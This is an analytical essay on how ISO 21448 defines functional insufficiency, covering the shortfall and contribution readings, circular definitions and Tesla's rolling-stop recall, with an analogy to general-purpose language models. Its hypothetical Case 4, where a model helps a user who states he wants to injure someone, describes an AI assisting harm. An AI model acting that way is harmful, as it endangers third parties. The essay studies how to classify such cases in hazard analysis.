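# Functional insufficiency in ISO 21448 and harm from functions that work as specified

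## What the standards mean by malfunction and insufficiency, and the case in question

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles that steer, brake or drive themselves, wholly or in part. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022 under the title *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which engineers shorten to SOTIF. It deals with accidents in which the vehicle does something dangerous even though nothing in it has broken and the software runs as written. For example, a sensor may miss an obstacle in a certain light. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency.

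The question is whether "functional insufficiency" also describes a function that its developer intended, that works as specified, and that still contributes to harm. The question arises most clearly with general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks their developers never listed in advance. Such a model may correctly answer a question about a dangerous subject, and someone may come to harm as a result. An assessor must then enter a cause in the hazard analysis, the record of how a product can injure people and why. "Malfunction" seems wrong, because the model did what the user asked. Whether "insufficiency" fits better depends on how the standard defines it.

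### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO 21448 takes its basic vocabulary from an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that this excludes damage to property, even to the car itself. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Neither standard requires zero risk. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, so one injury does not prove that a system was unsafe. A risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

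ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define "hazard" differently. In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item, the system under analysis. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or unintended behaviour, with respect to the item's design intent. When ISO (2022) adapted the definition of hazard for ISO 21448, it replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". A potential source of harm can therefore be a hazard even when the system behaves as designed, provided that the harm comes from hazardous behaviour, a term that ISO 21448 uses throughout but does not define.

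Both definitions are narrower than ordinary usage. A Korean glossary, *ISO 26262 용어*, reproduces a note from ISO 26262 that limits the standard's definition of hazard to that series and gives the general meaning as any potential source of harm.

### Which standard covers what

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of ISO 26262, covers only possible hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It applies if a software error makes a brake controller apply half force when it is meant to apply full force, but not if the controller applies exactly the force its designers chose and that force is too low. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, say this approach rests on an implicit assumption that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

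ISO makes the same observation in the introduction to ISO 21448, which says that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality to be safe. That assumption does not apply to ISO 21448, which lists a poor specification among the causes it covers. An assessor who applies it there, which is an easy mistake to make, will wrongly conclude that a specification can never be at fault.

The division between the two standards is partly a matter of convenience. ISO admits that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning faults built in during development, but keeps them apart because the remedies differ. Engineers fix a fault by restoring the specified behaviour, whereas an insufficiency may require them to rewrite the specification, restrict the conditions in which the function runs, or have the function hand control back to the driver. According to *Safety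 integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), developers spend additional effort on keeping the activities and documents of the two frameworks aligned.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, they rated the feature's unintended activation under ISO 26262 as "quality management", the grade for risks that need no special safety measures. They then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448. Its perception software could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one, and the driver would let go of the wheel while the car still needed steering. The engineers rated the possible injuries as severe and life-threatening,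 the second of three severity levels, and concluded that the developer would have to assess the remaining risk.

Insufficiencies are also common. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reports on an investigation of disengagements, which occur when automated driving breaks off during supervised tests. The investigators attributed 14% of them to a fault and 69% to a functional insufficiency. Disengagements are not injuries, so these figures are weak evidence of how much harm each cause does.

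### The two kinds of functional insufficiency

A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency.

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions activate it. One of ISO's examples is adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set distance behind the vehicle in front. If the specification of that distance is incomplete, the car may follow too closely. In another ISO example, the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process the sign appropriately.

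A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way. The specification may be right, but the equipment cannot meet it in every situation. ISO's examples include a sensor's limited range of perception and limited computing performance.

Under both definitions, an insufficiency may contribute either to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to prevent, or detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. ISO 21448 defines misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend, and it excludes use intended to cause harm. Indirect misuse makes a dangerous manoeuvre harder to control or its consequences worse, without initiating the manoeuvre. For example, a driver who should be supervising the car may fall asleep. A camera that should detect the sleeping driver but does not has a functional insufficiency of its own.

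The same component can have either kind of insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, class a detection range poorly chosen for the intended roads as an insufficiency of specification. If the designers had specified enough range and the sensor had fallen short of it, that would be a performance insufficiency. The paper also gives a vehicle-level example, in which the specification prescribes inadequate braking for some scenario. In that case, every component can work exactly as specified.

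By definition, a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with indirect misuse. Until someone has established that link, ISO allows only the term "potential functional insufficiency". Every specification has gaps, so finding one, or finding a limit in a device, is not enough to show an insufficiency. The assessor has to trace the gap or limit to one of these outcomes.

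### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 contains a cause-and-effect model for tracing how a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour, and one of ISO's own examples illustrates it. A car with automatic emergency braking is travelling along a highway when something about the circumstances, perhaps the position of a road sign on a bend, makes the system mistake the sign for a vehicle ahead. Those circumstances are the triggering condition. They activate an existing insufficiency, which is that the perception software is not accurate enough to tell signs from vehicles in every setting. The perception component then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. That output makes the car brake hard for no reason, which is the hazardous behaviour.

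Nobody has been harmed yet, but there is a hazard, which is the potential for a collision from behind. It becomes a hazardous event when the braking happens in a situation where it can injure people, in this case with a second car following closely. The second driver may still brake or change lanes in time. Harm occurs only if nobody gains sufficient control of the event.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that whether an error is hazardous depends on how large it is and how long it lasts. An object detector that misses an obstacle in one camera image may cause no danger, because the car can brake a little harder a moment later, but the car may crash if the detector keeps missing it.

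In the notes to its diagrams, ISO writes that the surrounding scenario and the failure to control the event are contributing factors but not the source of the harm. The source is the hazard, which comes from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. This distinction works well when the vehicle itself makes the dangerous move and other people merely fail to avoid the result, but less clearly when a person takes a machine's output and does the dangerous thing.

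### A vehicle standard applied to a language model

ISO 21448 does not apply to a language model on a website. It covers only series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and within them only functions whose safety depends on proper situational awareness derived from complex sensors and processing algorithms. An assessor therefore cannot declare a chatbot compliant with ISO 21448 or in breach of it. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, so its wording may change.

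ISO 21448 can apply to language models when manufacturers build them into cars. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) places language-model components in driver assistance under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and argues that correct nominal behaviour is not enough for these systems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reports a small experiment (a sample of 30) with language models in control of vehicle functions, and treats refusal as a hazard-relevant failure mode, alongside very slow responses and commands that produced the wrong kind of manoeuvre. A model that refuses to act in a car can endanger the occupants, whereas refusal is one of the main safeguards when someone asks a general-purpose model about a dangerous subject. Copying hazard-analysis entries from one field to the other could therefore misclassify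 a safeguard as a hazard, or a hazard as a safeguard.

The standard applies to a model outside a vehicle only by analogy, and the analogy has to prove useful. Some terms translate easily. "Vehicle level" becomes the whole product as the user meets it, including the model and any filters and access limits around it. A triggering condition becomes a particular request or turn in a conversation. The analogy is weaker elsewhere. A car acts directly on the road, whereas a model's text usually injures nobody until a person acts on it, unless the developer has given the model tools to act with. Situational awareness is also a loose fit, because the model often lacks knowledge of who is asking and why, which a better sensor would not supply.

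*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that the AI community has done little to adapt the general techniques of system and software safety, and recommends that it do so. It also finds major limitations in applying those techniques unchanged. For example, formal methods, which use mathematics to verify a design, would have to cover data lineage (the history of the data behind a model) before they could properly address a machine-learning model's behaviour.

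The terms are also hard to apply to some cases involving road vehicles, the field they were written for. Koopman and Widen describe driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped in place as a precaution against crashing and so obstructed emergency crews. The fire department eventually reported 74 cases of interference. None definitively led to an injury, but delaying an emergency crew puts somebody at risk, and the usual definitions focus on crashes.

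### Four cases

Four cases are enough to separate the points in dispute. All four involve bodily injury, which counts as harm even under the narrow definition.

- Case 1: a well-meaning user gets a wrong answer and comes to harm. He asks how much of a common painkiller he can safely take, the model gives too high a figure, and he falls ill.
- Case 2: a well-meaning user gets an accurate answer and someone comes to harm. She asks how to remove the guard from a workshop saw for cleaning. The model explains it correctly, she forgets to put the guard back, and a colleague cuts his hand.
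- Case 3: a user with a concealed harmful purpose gets an accurate answer. He presents his question about a dangerous subject as study, nothing in the conversation gives him away, and he uses the answer to injure someone.
- Case 4: the user states the harmful purpose and the model helps. He writes that he wants to injure someone, asks for assistance and receives it.

If the analogy is accepted, Case 1 is clearly an insufficiency. The developer wanted correct answers about medicines, the model could not reliably give them, and a particular question exposed the limit. This is a performance insufficiency, and every link of the causal chain is present. It is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, even though a wrong dose could be described as unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. No component has failed, no line of code needs correcting, and ISO expressly assigns the functional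 insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. If the developer had never specified how the model should handle questions about doses, the case would instead be an insufficiency of specification, which is also a functional insufficiency.

The model's part in Cases 2, 3 and 4 is called hazardous help, meaning an accurate answer or competent action that does what the user asked and contributes to harm. Calling it that does not imply that it is hazardous behaviour in ISO's sense.

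Case 2 is disputed because the model performed its assigned task adequately. Any insufficiency would seem to lie in the specification, which let the model explain the guard without, say, a reminder to refit it. Readers of the definition disagree on whether a specification can be insufficient when the function follows it exactly. A safety recall in the United States, cited by Koopman and Widen, is a partial parallel. The maker of a driving automation system had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and the recall treated this behaviour as a defect even though the cars did as programmed. The parallel is only partial because traffic law already forbade rolling through stop signs, while no comparable rule forbids explaining how to clean a saw.

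In Case 3, the user may receive word for word the answer an honest student would have received. But he intends to cause harm, so his use is not what ISO means by misuse. It is unclear whether the harm is then excluded from the analysis or just not classed as misuse.

Case 4 involves the same intention, but here the purpose was visible to the model. If the developer had specified a refusal, the model departed from the specification by helping, and Case 4 begins to resemble Case 1 because the model failed to do something its developer wanted. If the developer had not specified a refusal, the model did as specified, and the assessor faces the same difficulty as in Case 2, though far fewer people would call the specification adequate here.

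## Whether a specification can be insufficient when the function does exactly what it says

In ISO's cruise-control example, the rule for the distance to the vehicle in front is incomplete. Suppose instead that the rule is complete and requires the car to stay half a second behind the vehicle in front, at every speed and in all weather. The car follows the rule precisely, but when the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car runs into it and a passenger breaks a wrist. The rule was a bad one, even though it was complete, no part failed and no sensor missed anything.

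ISO's definitions can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions about the half-second rule. On the shortfall reading, an insufficiency is a failure to achieve the behaviour the developer intended, and the intended behaviour counts as safe. The rule is then a poor decision but not an insufficiency, because the car did what its developer wanted. On the contribution reading, a specification is insufficient whenever it contributes to hazardous behaviour, regardless of what its developer wanted, so the rule is an insufficiency.

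The assessment of Case 2, the workshop saw, also depends on which reading is right. If the shortfall reading is right, the assessor has no functional insufficiency to record. If the contribution reading is right, the model's compliance with its specification does not rule one out, and the assessor still has to decide whether the explanation was hazardous behaviour.

### Support for the shortfall reading

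Ordinary English favours the shortfall reading, because a thing is insufficient when there is too little of it for some purpose. ISO's examples fit this reading, since the cruise-control specification lacks part of a rule, the road-sign specification lacks a sign, and the examples of performance insufficiency are also shortages. ISO's definitions give no example of a complete specification that leads a vehicle into danger.

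The view that an insufficiency must be a departure from intended behaviour has firmer support in a note to the definition of that term. ISO writes there that the behaviour the developer specified, "while not representing unreasonable risk", might not match what the driver expects. Read literally, this means that intended behaviour never carries unreasonable risk, so such risk can arise only when the vehicle departs from it.

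A subordinate clause is weak support for that conclusion. The note is about drivers' expectations, and ISO needs the clause to identify cases where a car surprises its driver without endangering anyone, for example by braking earlier than the driver would have. The clause may also describe what the developer believes about a finished specification. That belief can be mistaken, because according to another ISO note, an insufficiency of specification can be unknown at a given point in a system's life.

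Even if the clause were true in general, it would not rule out the contribution reading. The clause concerns unreasonable risk, but the definition of insufficiency concerns hazardous behaviour, and a vehicle can show hazardous behaviour while its overall risk stays reasonable. Developers test against a validation target to show that risk is acceptable, and ISO's example of such a target permits one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity in a given number of parking manoeuvres. A specification could contribute to that behaviour and still leave the risk acceptable.

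The assumption that the intended functionality is safe comes from ISO 26262, not ISO 21448, so it does not support the shortfall reading.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first system for automated driving in motorway traffic jams, illustrates the effect of the assumption with potholes. Under ISO 26262, developers analyse potholes only if the system description contains a requirement about them, such as slowing down on bad surfaces. Without that requirement, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not deviated from its specified behaviour, so the analysis identifies no malfunction and leads to no safety requirement or protection against potholes.

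### Support for the contribution reading

The word "possibly" in ISO's phrase "possibly incomplete" leaves room for a complete specification that is insufficient for some other reason. If only incomplete specifications could be insufficient, ISO could have written "incomplete specification". The rest of the definition tests for effects, regardless of the developer's aims.

ISO's note that insufficiencies have bad outcomes "by definition" establishes that every insufficiency leads to a bad outcome, but not that every specification with a bad outcome is an insufficiency. The contribution reading needs both. The second comes from the definition itself, which applies in both directions, so a specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the stated way is an insufficiency.

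The standard's scope supports the same conclusion. It covers hazards from two sources: (a) "the insufficiencies of specification of the intended functionality at the vehicle level" and (b) insufficiencies of specification or performance in the implementation of the electrical and electronic elements. Since item (b) covers implementation, item (a) must concern what the developer set out to build.

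ISO states more directly in the introduction that both the intended functionality and its implementation can cause hazardous behaviour in systems free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. It lists modifying the vehicle's functionality as one remedy for hazardous scenarios that developers discover during their analysis, which suggests that the functionality itself can be at fault.

### Why a specification cannot fall short of itself

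The main argument against the shortfall reading combines two of ISO's definitions. Intended functionality is "specified functionality", and intended behaviour is the behaviour of the intended functionality. Intended behaviour is therefore whatever the specified functionality does, so a car that follows its specification exactly always shows its intended behaviour.

If an insufficiency were a shortfall from intended behaviour, a car that follows its specification could never have one at the vehicle level, however bad the specification was. Item (a) of the standard's scope would then cover nothing, although ISO lists it first.

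The argument applies only at the top level. At lower levels, an engineer can measure one specification against another. If the vehicle must stop for obstacles at motorway speed and its detector's specification requires a range of only thirty metres, the detector's specification falls short of the vehicle's. The shortfall reading handles that case well. But the vehicle-level specification has none above it, so anyone who calls it defective needs a standard from outside the specifications.

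In its examples, ISO compares what the system does with what would have been safe or appropriate. In the cruise-control example, the incomplete specification results in the car not keeping "a safe distance". ISO does not say that the car failed to keep the distance its developer had in mind. In the road-sign example, the system cannot process the sign "appropriately".

The shortfall reading would also leave a gap between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 does not cover the half-second rule, because the car did not deviate from its design intent. If ISO 21448 did not cover it either, no other standard in ISO's overview of safety topics would clearly cover it. Yet ISO says that an acceptable level of safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from every hazard associated with the intended functionality and its implementation.

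### What the developer had in mind

A defender of the shortfall reading can reply that the developer's intention goes beyond the written text. In another note, ISO says that intended behaviour is what the developer "considers to be the nominal functionality", and people usually have more in mind than they write down. The developer of the cruise control presumably wanted a safe distance in every situation but wrote a rule that covered only some of them. The specification falls short of that unwritten intention, so item (a) of the scope covers at least this case.

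This is a fair reply, and it accounts for both of ISO's examples. It also fits the common practice of finding errors in a specification by asking the people who wrote it what they meant. But it doesn't account for the half-second rule, where the developer wrote down exactly what he wanted.

If a specification is insufficient only when its developer overlooked something, the classification depends on the developer's state of mind. Two cars might both follow half a second behind the vehicle ahead in heavy rain, one because its developer forgot about rain and the other because its developer considered rain and decided that half a second was enough. The distances and injuries are the same, but only the first specification would be insufficient. The distinction has some use for managers, because forgetting calls for a wider search for scenarios and misjudging calls for a review of decisions. In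 a hazard analysis, however, both cars need the same remedy, and an assessor with only the documents may be unable to tell which developer wrote which rule.

The rest of the note raises a further problem for the defender. According to ISO, the developer judges what is nominal "considering capability limitations due to inherent characteristics of the components and technology used". A limit that the developer knows about and accepts is therefore part of the intended behaviour. On the shortfall reading, a camera with a known blind spot would have no performance insufficiency, because the developer had allowed for it. But ISO expressly says that performance insufficiencies can be known, and one of its examples of misuse involves a highway assistant "with known perception issues". The shortfall reading therefore has difficulty explaining even performance insufficiencies, which should be its easiest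 case.

The contribution reading fits more of the text and leaves fewer provisions without a purpose. Its drawback is that the developer's intention no longer plays a part in the definition, which depends entirely on what counts as hazardous behaviour.

### An undefined term and a circle of definitions

ISO 21448 never defines hazardous behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) examined the consequences in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, which studies how a manufacturer could prove with numbers that a vehicle meets the standard.

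Putze and colleagues found that the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. The standard's diagrams show hazardous behaviour as behaviour that is caused by functional insufficiencies, once a triggering condition has activated them, and that may lead to a hazard. But the standard defines hazard, functional insufficiency and triggering condition by reference to hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues conclude that ISO has not clearly defined even the safety of the intended functionality, which is the subject of the standard.

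The problem also has legal consequences. According to the paper, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and under the German rules on vehicles with autonomous driving functions, compliance with the standard is enough to show that a safety assessment meets the state of the art.

Their repair starts from harm, which ISO defines without reference to the other terms. It has two steps.

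1. A hazard becomes any potential source of harm. This is the general definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, and it does not mention hazardous behaviour.
2. Hazardous behaviour becomes "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard".

The remaining definitions can then stay as ISO wrote them. They define hazard in terms of harm, hazardous behaviour in terms of hazard, and both triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies in terms of hazardous behaviour.

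None of these steps refers to the developer's intention, so the repaired definitions support the contribution reading. Putze and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a self-driving car follows a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car can observe the load only to a limited extent, which is a performance insufficiency, so it does not increase its distance. If the ice falls, the car carries out an evasive manoeuvre that its developers specified for falling loads. Even if the car performs the manoeuvre as specified, it may endanger a vehicle in the next lane or begin to swerve. Putze and colleagues therefore class the specification of the manoeuvre as a functional insufficiency.

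The repair is meant to make the terms consistent, but the paper warns that consistent terms are not necessarily reasonable or useful. It gives the example of equating intended functionality with specified functionality, when society's demands, the engineers' intention and the resulting specification can all differ. In the case of the half-second rule, the specification matches the engineers' intention but not society's demands.

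### The repaired definitions applied to Cases 2, 3 and 4

Putze and colleagues wrote about vehicles, not language models. But if the analogy between the two holds, their definitions give fairly definite results for hazardous help.

In Case 2, the model's explanation leads to a saw running without its guard. An unguarded saw is a potential source of harm, so the explanation is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The specification contributed by allowing the model to give the explanation without a reminder to refit the guard, so Case 2 counts as an insufficiency of specification. This holds even though the reminder was an omission, because Putze and colleagues stress that omissions, such as a car failing to adjust its distance, make up an important share of hazardous behaviour.

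The result is less certain under ISO's unrepaired definition of hazard, which requires the hazard to be "caused by" hazardous behaviour. Someone could object that the user caused it when she took the guard off and forgot to put it back. The repaired definition requires only that the behaviour can lead to a hazard, however many human decisions come in between.

Case 3 shows how broad the definition is. If the model's words can lead to a hazard when a user with a concealed purpose receives them, then giving them is hazardous behaviour, even when the person asking is an honest student. This is because the definition classifies what the functionality does by what it could lead to, regardless of what happens in a particular case. Whether the user's intention puts the harm out of scope altogether is a separate question.

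If the developer in Case 4 specified a refusal, the model's help is a performance insufficiency on both readings, as in Case 1. If the developer specified no refusal, the specification contributed to the behaviour, so it is insufficient on the contribution reading. On the shortfall reading, it is insufficient only if the developer wanted a refusal but left it out.

The repaired definition behind these results is too broad because "can lead" has no lower limit. Instructions for sharpening a kitchen knife can also lead to a potential source of harm, as can correct directions to a swimming pool. The definition would therefore count much of what a useful model does as hazardous behaviour. It needs a threshold from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate in ISO 21448 is unreasonable risk.

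### Incomplete and incorrect specifications

Summaries of ISO 21448 differ in how they describe insufficient specifications. Koopman and Widen write that the standard deals with "incomplete requirements" and technical limitations, both generally beyond the scope of ISO 26262. They say ISO acknowledges that requirements may have gaps because public roads are complex, and expects developers to fill enough of those gaps before releasing a vehicle.

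This need not imply the shortfall reading. A set of requirements is incomplete only compared with some larger set. Koopman and Widen judge completeness by safety, since they say ISO presumes that developers can write specifications "complete-enough" to remove unreasonable risk. By that measure, the half-second rule is also incomplete, because it does not require a longer distance.

Any bad rule can be redescribed in this way as a missing requirement, but doing so hides the difference between adding a requirement and replacing one. A developer who forgot a road sign can add it and leave the rest of the specification alone. If the specification sets a following gap of half a second, however, adding a requirement for two seconds creates a contradiction. The developer has to delete the old rule, which somebody may have chosen for a reason, such as stopping other drivers from cutting in. Someone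 who looks only for missing requirements may never question that rule.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid this difficulty by counting "incorrectly specified vehicle behavior" as an insufficiency of specification. They therefore conclude that engineers who identify hazards should examine the safety of both the specified behaviour and deviations from it. For the deviations, they recommend an established technique in which engineers use guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to ask what would happen if the vehicle did not brake, braked too much or braked too little.

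Their worked example mainly covers the deviations. A table pairs the intended behaviours of an automated speed control with corresponding hazardous behaviours, all of which are deviations, such as "unintended insufficient braking" or "unintended acceleration". No entry describes a vehicle that is dangerous because it does what its developer intended.

This is because the table lists "maintaining a safe distance when following a vehicle" as an intended behaviour, which makes every unsafe distance a deviation, including a gap of half a second. A defender of the shortfall reading could describe every intention in terms of safety. The two readings would then classify every case alike, but only because the description of the intention would include the outside standard, and someone would still have to say what distance is safe.

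The same can be done with a language model. The explanation in Case 2 fell short of the developer's intention if that intention was "to help users without contributing to injury", but not if it was "to answer questions about workshop tools correctly". The assessor could get either result by choosing how to phrase the intention, which is a good reason not to let the classification depend on it.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* instead ties functional insufficiencies to the modules that perceive the surroundings and make decisions, and mentions a safe intended functionality at the vehicle level as a further concern of ISO 21448. It also distinguishes a sensor insufficiency from the intended functionality, adding that the intended behaviour "is certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian". That is true of sensors, but if functional insufficiencies belonged only to the modules,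 the standard would not cover an unsafe intended functionality, because ISO defines the safety of the intended functionality entirely in terms of hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. The paper avoids the term "safety of the intended functionality", which it calls misleading for highly automated vehicles.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) comes closer to providing an external criterion for judging a specification. It says that insufficiencies of specification can arise from missing knowledge of the behaviour that the operating environment requires. That behaviour may differ from what the developer wants without the developer knowing. The paper observes that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for addressing insufficiencies of specification. The paper also proposes such a method, which refines the specification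 according to risk. ISO 21448 therefore gives an assessor who adopts the contribution reading less help in judging a specification than in judging a sensor.

### The objection that every harm becomes an insufficiency

A critic may say that if a specification is insufficient whenever it contributes to hazardous behaviour, then every accident shows an insufficiency and the word explains nothing, because whoever wrote the specification could always have written something else.

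The first part of this is overstated, because ISO assigns the causes of many harms to other standards. ISO 26262 covers a broken brake valve, a cybersecurity standard covers an attack that exploits a weakness in the vehicle's security, and a laser standard covers eye damage from a laser sensor's beam. None of these causes becomes a functional insufficiency on the contribution reading.

The contribution reading also does not make every contribution blameworthy. An insufficiency is a finding in an analysis, and developers may release a vehicle that still has insufficiencies if the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge this, they set acceptance criteria, which ISO notes can consist of physical parameters that define when a specific behaviour counts as hazardous. For instance, a developer might compare an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known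 to control, and so tolerate only small tugs.

The critic is right that the bare entry "insufficiency of specification" explains very little, because the definition already contains the bad outcome. Some other specification would always have avoided the harm. For example, one that kept the car in its garage would prevent every collision. ISO gives no test for when a specification has contributed enough to count. A useful entry therefore names the particular rule or omission, the condition that activated it, and a change that would have prevented the behaviour while keeping the function useful. In Case 2, the model could have added one sentence about refitting the guard.

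The category also tells the assessor something about probability. Putze and colleagues break the probability of a harm into a chain:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The vertical bar means "given that". The sum runs over all known combinations of T, B and E that can lead to H, assuming that H has no other source. The formula is meant to correct an example in an annex of ISO 21448, which considers only one hazardous behaviour at a time and treats some of the later probabilities as independent of the system.

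The second factor, P(B | T), is the probability that the hazardous behaviour occurs once the triggering condition is present. With a performance insufficiency, this probability is often well below 1. Perception software may mistake a certain road sign for a vehicle on some approaches but not others, and better software will lower the probability. When a function faithfully follows a dangerous rule, the probability is close to 1. Neither a better sensor nor more careful programming will reduce it, and more careful programming may even make the car follow the rule more reliably. The developer has to rewrite the rule, make the triggering condition rarer or give people a better chance to control the result. An assessor who recorded the half-second rule as a performance insufficiency would send engineers to improve equipment that already works.

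### Tesla's rolling stop

The American recall over stop signs concerned a real function of this kind. In October 2020, Tesla sent software with a "rolling stop" function to drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" feature. The function let the car pass through an all-way stop, where every approaching road has a stop sign, without stopping completely.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for the function to operate:

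- the function was switched on in the feature's profile settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility on the approach was sufficient;
- every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If all seven conditions held, the car went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 miles per hour; otherwise, it stopped completely. The designers had evidently tried to confine the behaviour to situations where collisions seemed unlikely.

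Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and, the day after the second meeting, decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. On the official form, Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Under the cause of the defect, it wrote that the function "is designed to allow" the car to pass through a junction without a complete stop. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function, but stated that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of collision. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, the company said it had decided that a defect related to motor vehicle safety existed.

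ISO 26262 has no category for this, because the cars neither failed nor behaved in an unintended way. The shortfall reading of ISO 21448 has none either, because the cars rolled through as specified. Considering what the developer had in mind does not change the result, since the seven conditions leave little doubt that Tesla wanted the cars to do this. There is a shortfall only if we credit Tesla with a more general intention, such as obeying traffic law, and say that the specification failed to carry it out. Nothing in the recall report suggests that Tesla saw the matter that way.

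On the contribution reading, the case is easy to classify if we accept that entering the junction without stopping is hazardous behaviour. The triggering condition is the approach to an all-way stop with the other conditions satisfied. The car then enters without stopping, which could lead to a collision. If a cyclist arrives whom the car has not detected, there is a hazardous event. The cause is an insufficiency of specification at the vehicle level, which is item (a) in the scope of ISO 21448.

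Two of the conditions concern what the car detected, and a detector can miss a cyclist who is there. Such a miss would be a performance insufficiency on either reading, but it would be a second finding, and Tesla did not describe the defect in those terms. Tesla disabled the function with a software update and did not repair or improve the detection. ISO calls this kind of remedy a functional modification, which means an alteration of the functional specification.

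After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla treated the function as a safety defect even though it worked as designed and no one was known to have been harmed. This is unusual for NHTSA, whose recalls, according to Koopman and Widen, typically involve a breach of specific vehicle standards or, less often, a pattern of accidents. The recall does not prove that the contribution reading of ISO 21448 is correct, because American recall law has its own concept of a safety defect and Tesla did not mention ISO's in its report.

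Koopman and Widen also consider what would follow if the function had made roads safer overall, for example if a study had found that cars which roll through stop signs have fewer rear-end collisions. They think people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a system that automates breaking traffic laws. ISO's text gives some support for looking beyond overall safety. As Putze and colleagues quote it, developers must show that the remaining risk is below the acceptance criteria and also that no known scenario could lead to "an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Under the second requirement, fewer rear-end collisions would not make up for an unreasonable risk to pedestrians at junctions.

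### The revision of ISO 21448

ISO could settle the question in the current revision of the standard, either by defining hazardous behaviour or by stating whether a specification can be insufficient even when the function follows it exactly. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision on 14 October 2025. *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives the same start date and lists ISO's working group on functional safety as responsible.

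The project is still at an early stage. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, and a draft normally goes through committee, enquiry and approval stages before publication. The scope listed for the new edition has the same wording as in 2022. It still includes insufficiencies of specification of the intended functionality at the vehicle level as item (a) and excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

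The definitions may change even if the scope does not. ISO reworked them for the 2022 edition "in particular to clarify the hazard model", according to the foreword, and Putze and colleagues then found the circle in that model. Until ISO publishes a new edition, assessors have to work with the 2022 definitions.

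## Establishing what a general-purpose model is specified to do

An assessor can check a cruise control's specification to find how far the car must stay behind the vehicle in front. The developer of a general-purpose model never listed the question about the saw guard in Case 2, so the assessor has to decide what the model's specification is before recording whether the model followed it.

There are three plausible candidates:

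- the request specification, "do what the user asks";
- the policy specification, "do what the user asks, except what our written policy forbids";
- the risk specification, "help the user without creating unreasonable risk".

### Cases 2 and 4 under each candidate

Under the request specification, the model conforms in both cases. One user wanted to know how the guard comes off, the other wanted help injuring someone, and the model gave both what they asked for. If it had refused the user in Case 4, the assessor would have to record that it had failed to meet its specification.

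Under the policy specification, the result depends on the policy's wording. If the policy reads "Do not explain how to disable safety devices", the explanation in Case 2 departs from it, even though the user had a good reason to take the guard off. If the policy reads "Do not help anyone run a machine without its safety devices", the explanation conforms, because she asked only about cleaning. In Case 4, the help departs from a policy that bans helping people who state a violent purpose, but it conforms to one that only lists forbidden weapons if the user's method is not on the list.

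The model departs from the risk specification whenever its help creates an unreasonable risk. Few people would call the risk in Case 4 reasonable. Case 2 is harder to judge from the model's answer alone, because the assessor also needs to know how often people forget to refit a guard, how badly they get hurt and how much a reminder would help.

| Specification | Case 2: the saw guard | Case 4: the stated purpose |
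|---|---|---|
| Request | Conforms | Conforms |
| Policy | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Risk | Departs if the risk was unreasonable | Almost certainly departs |

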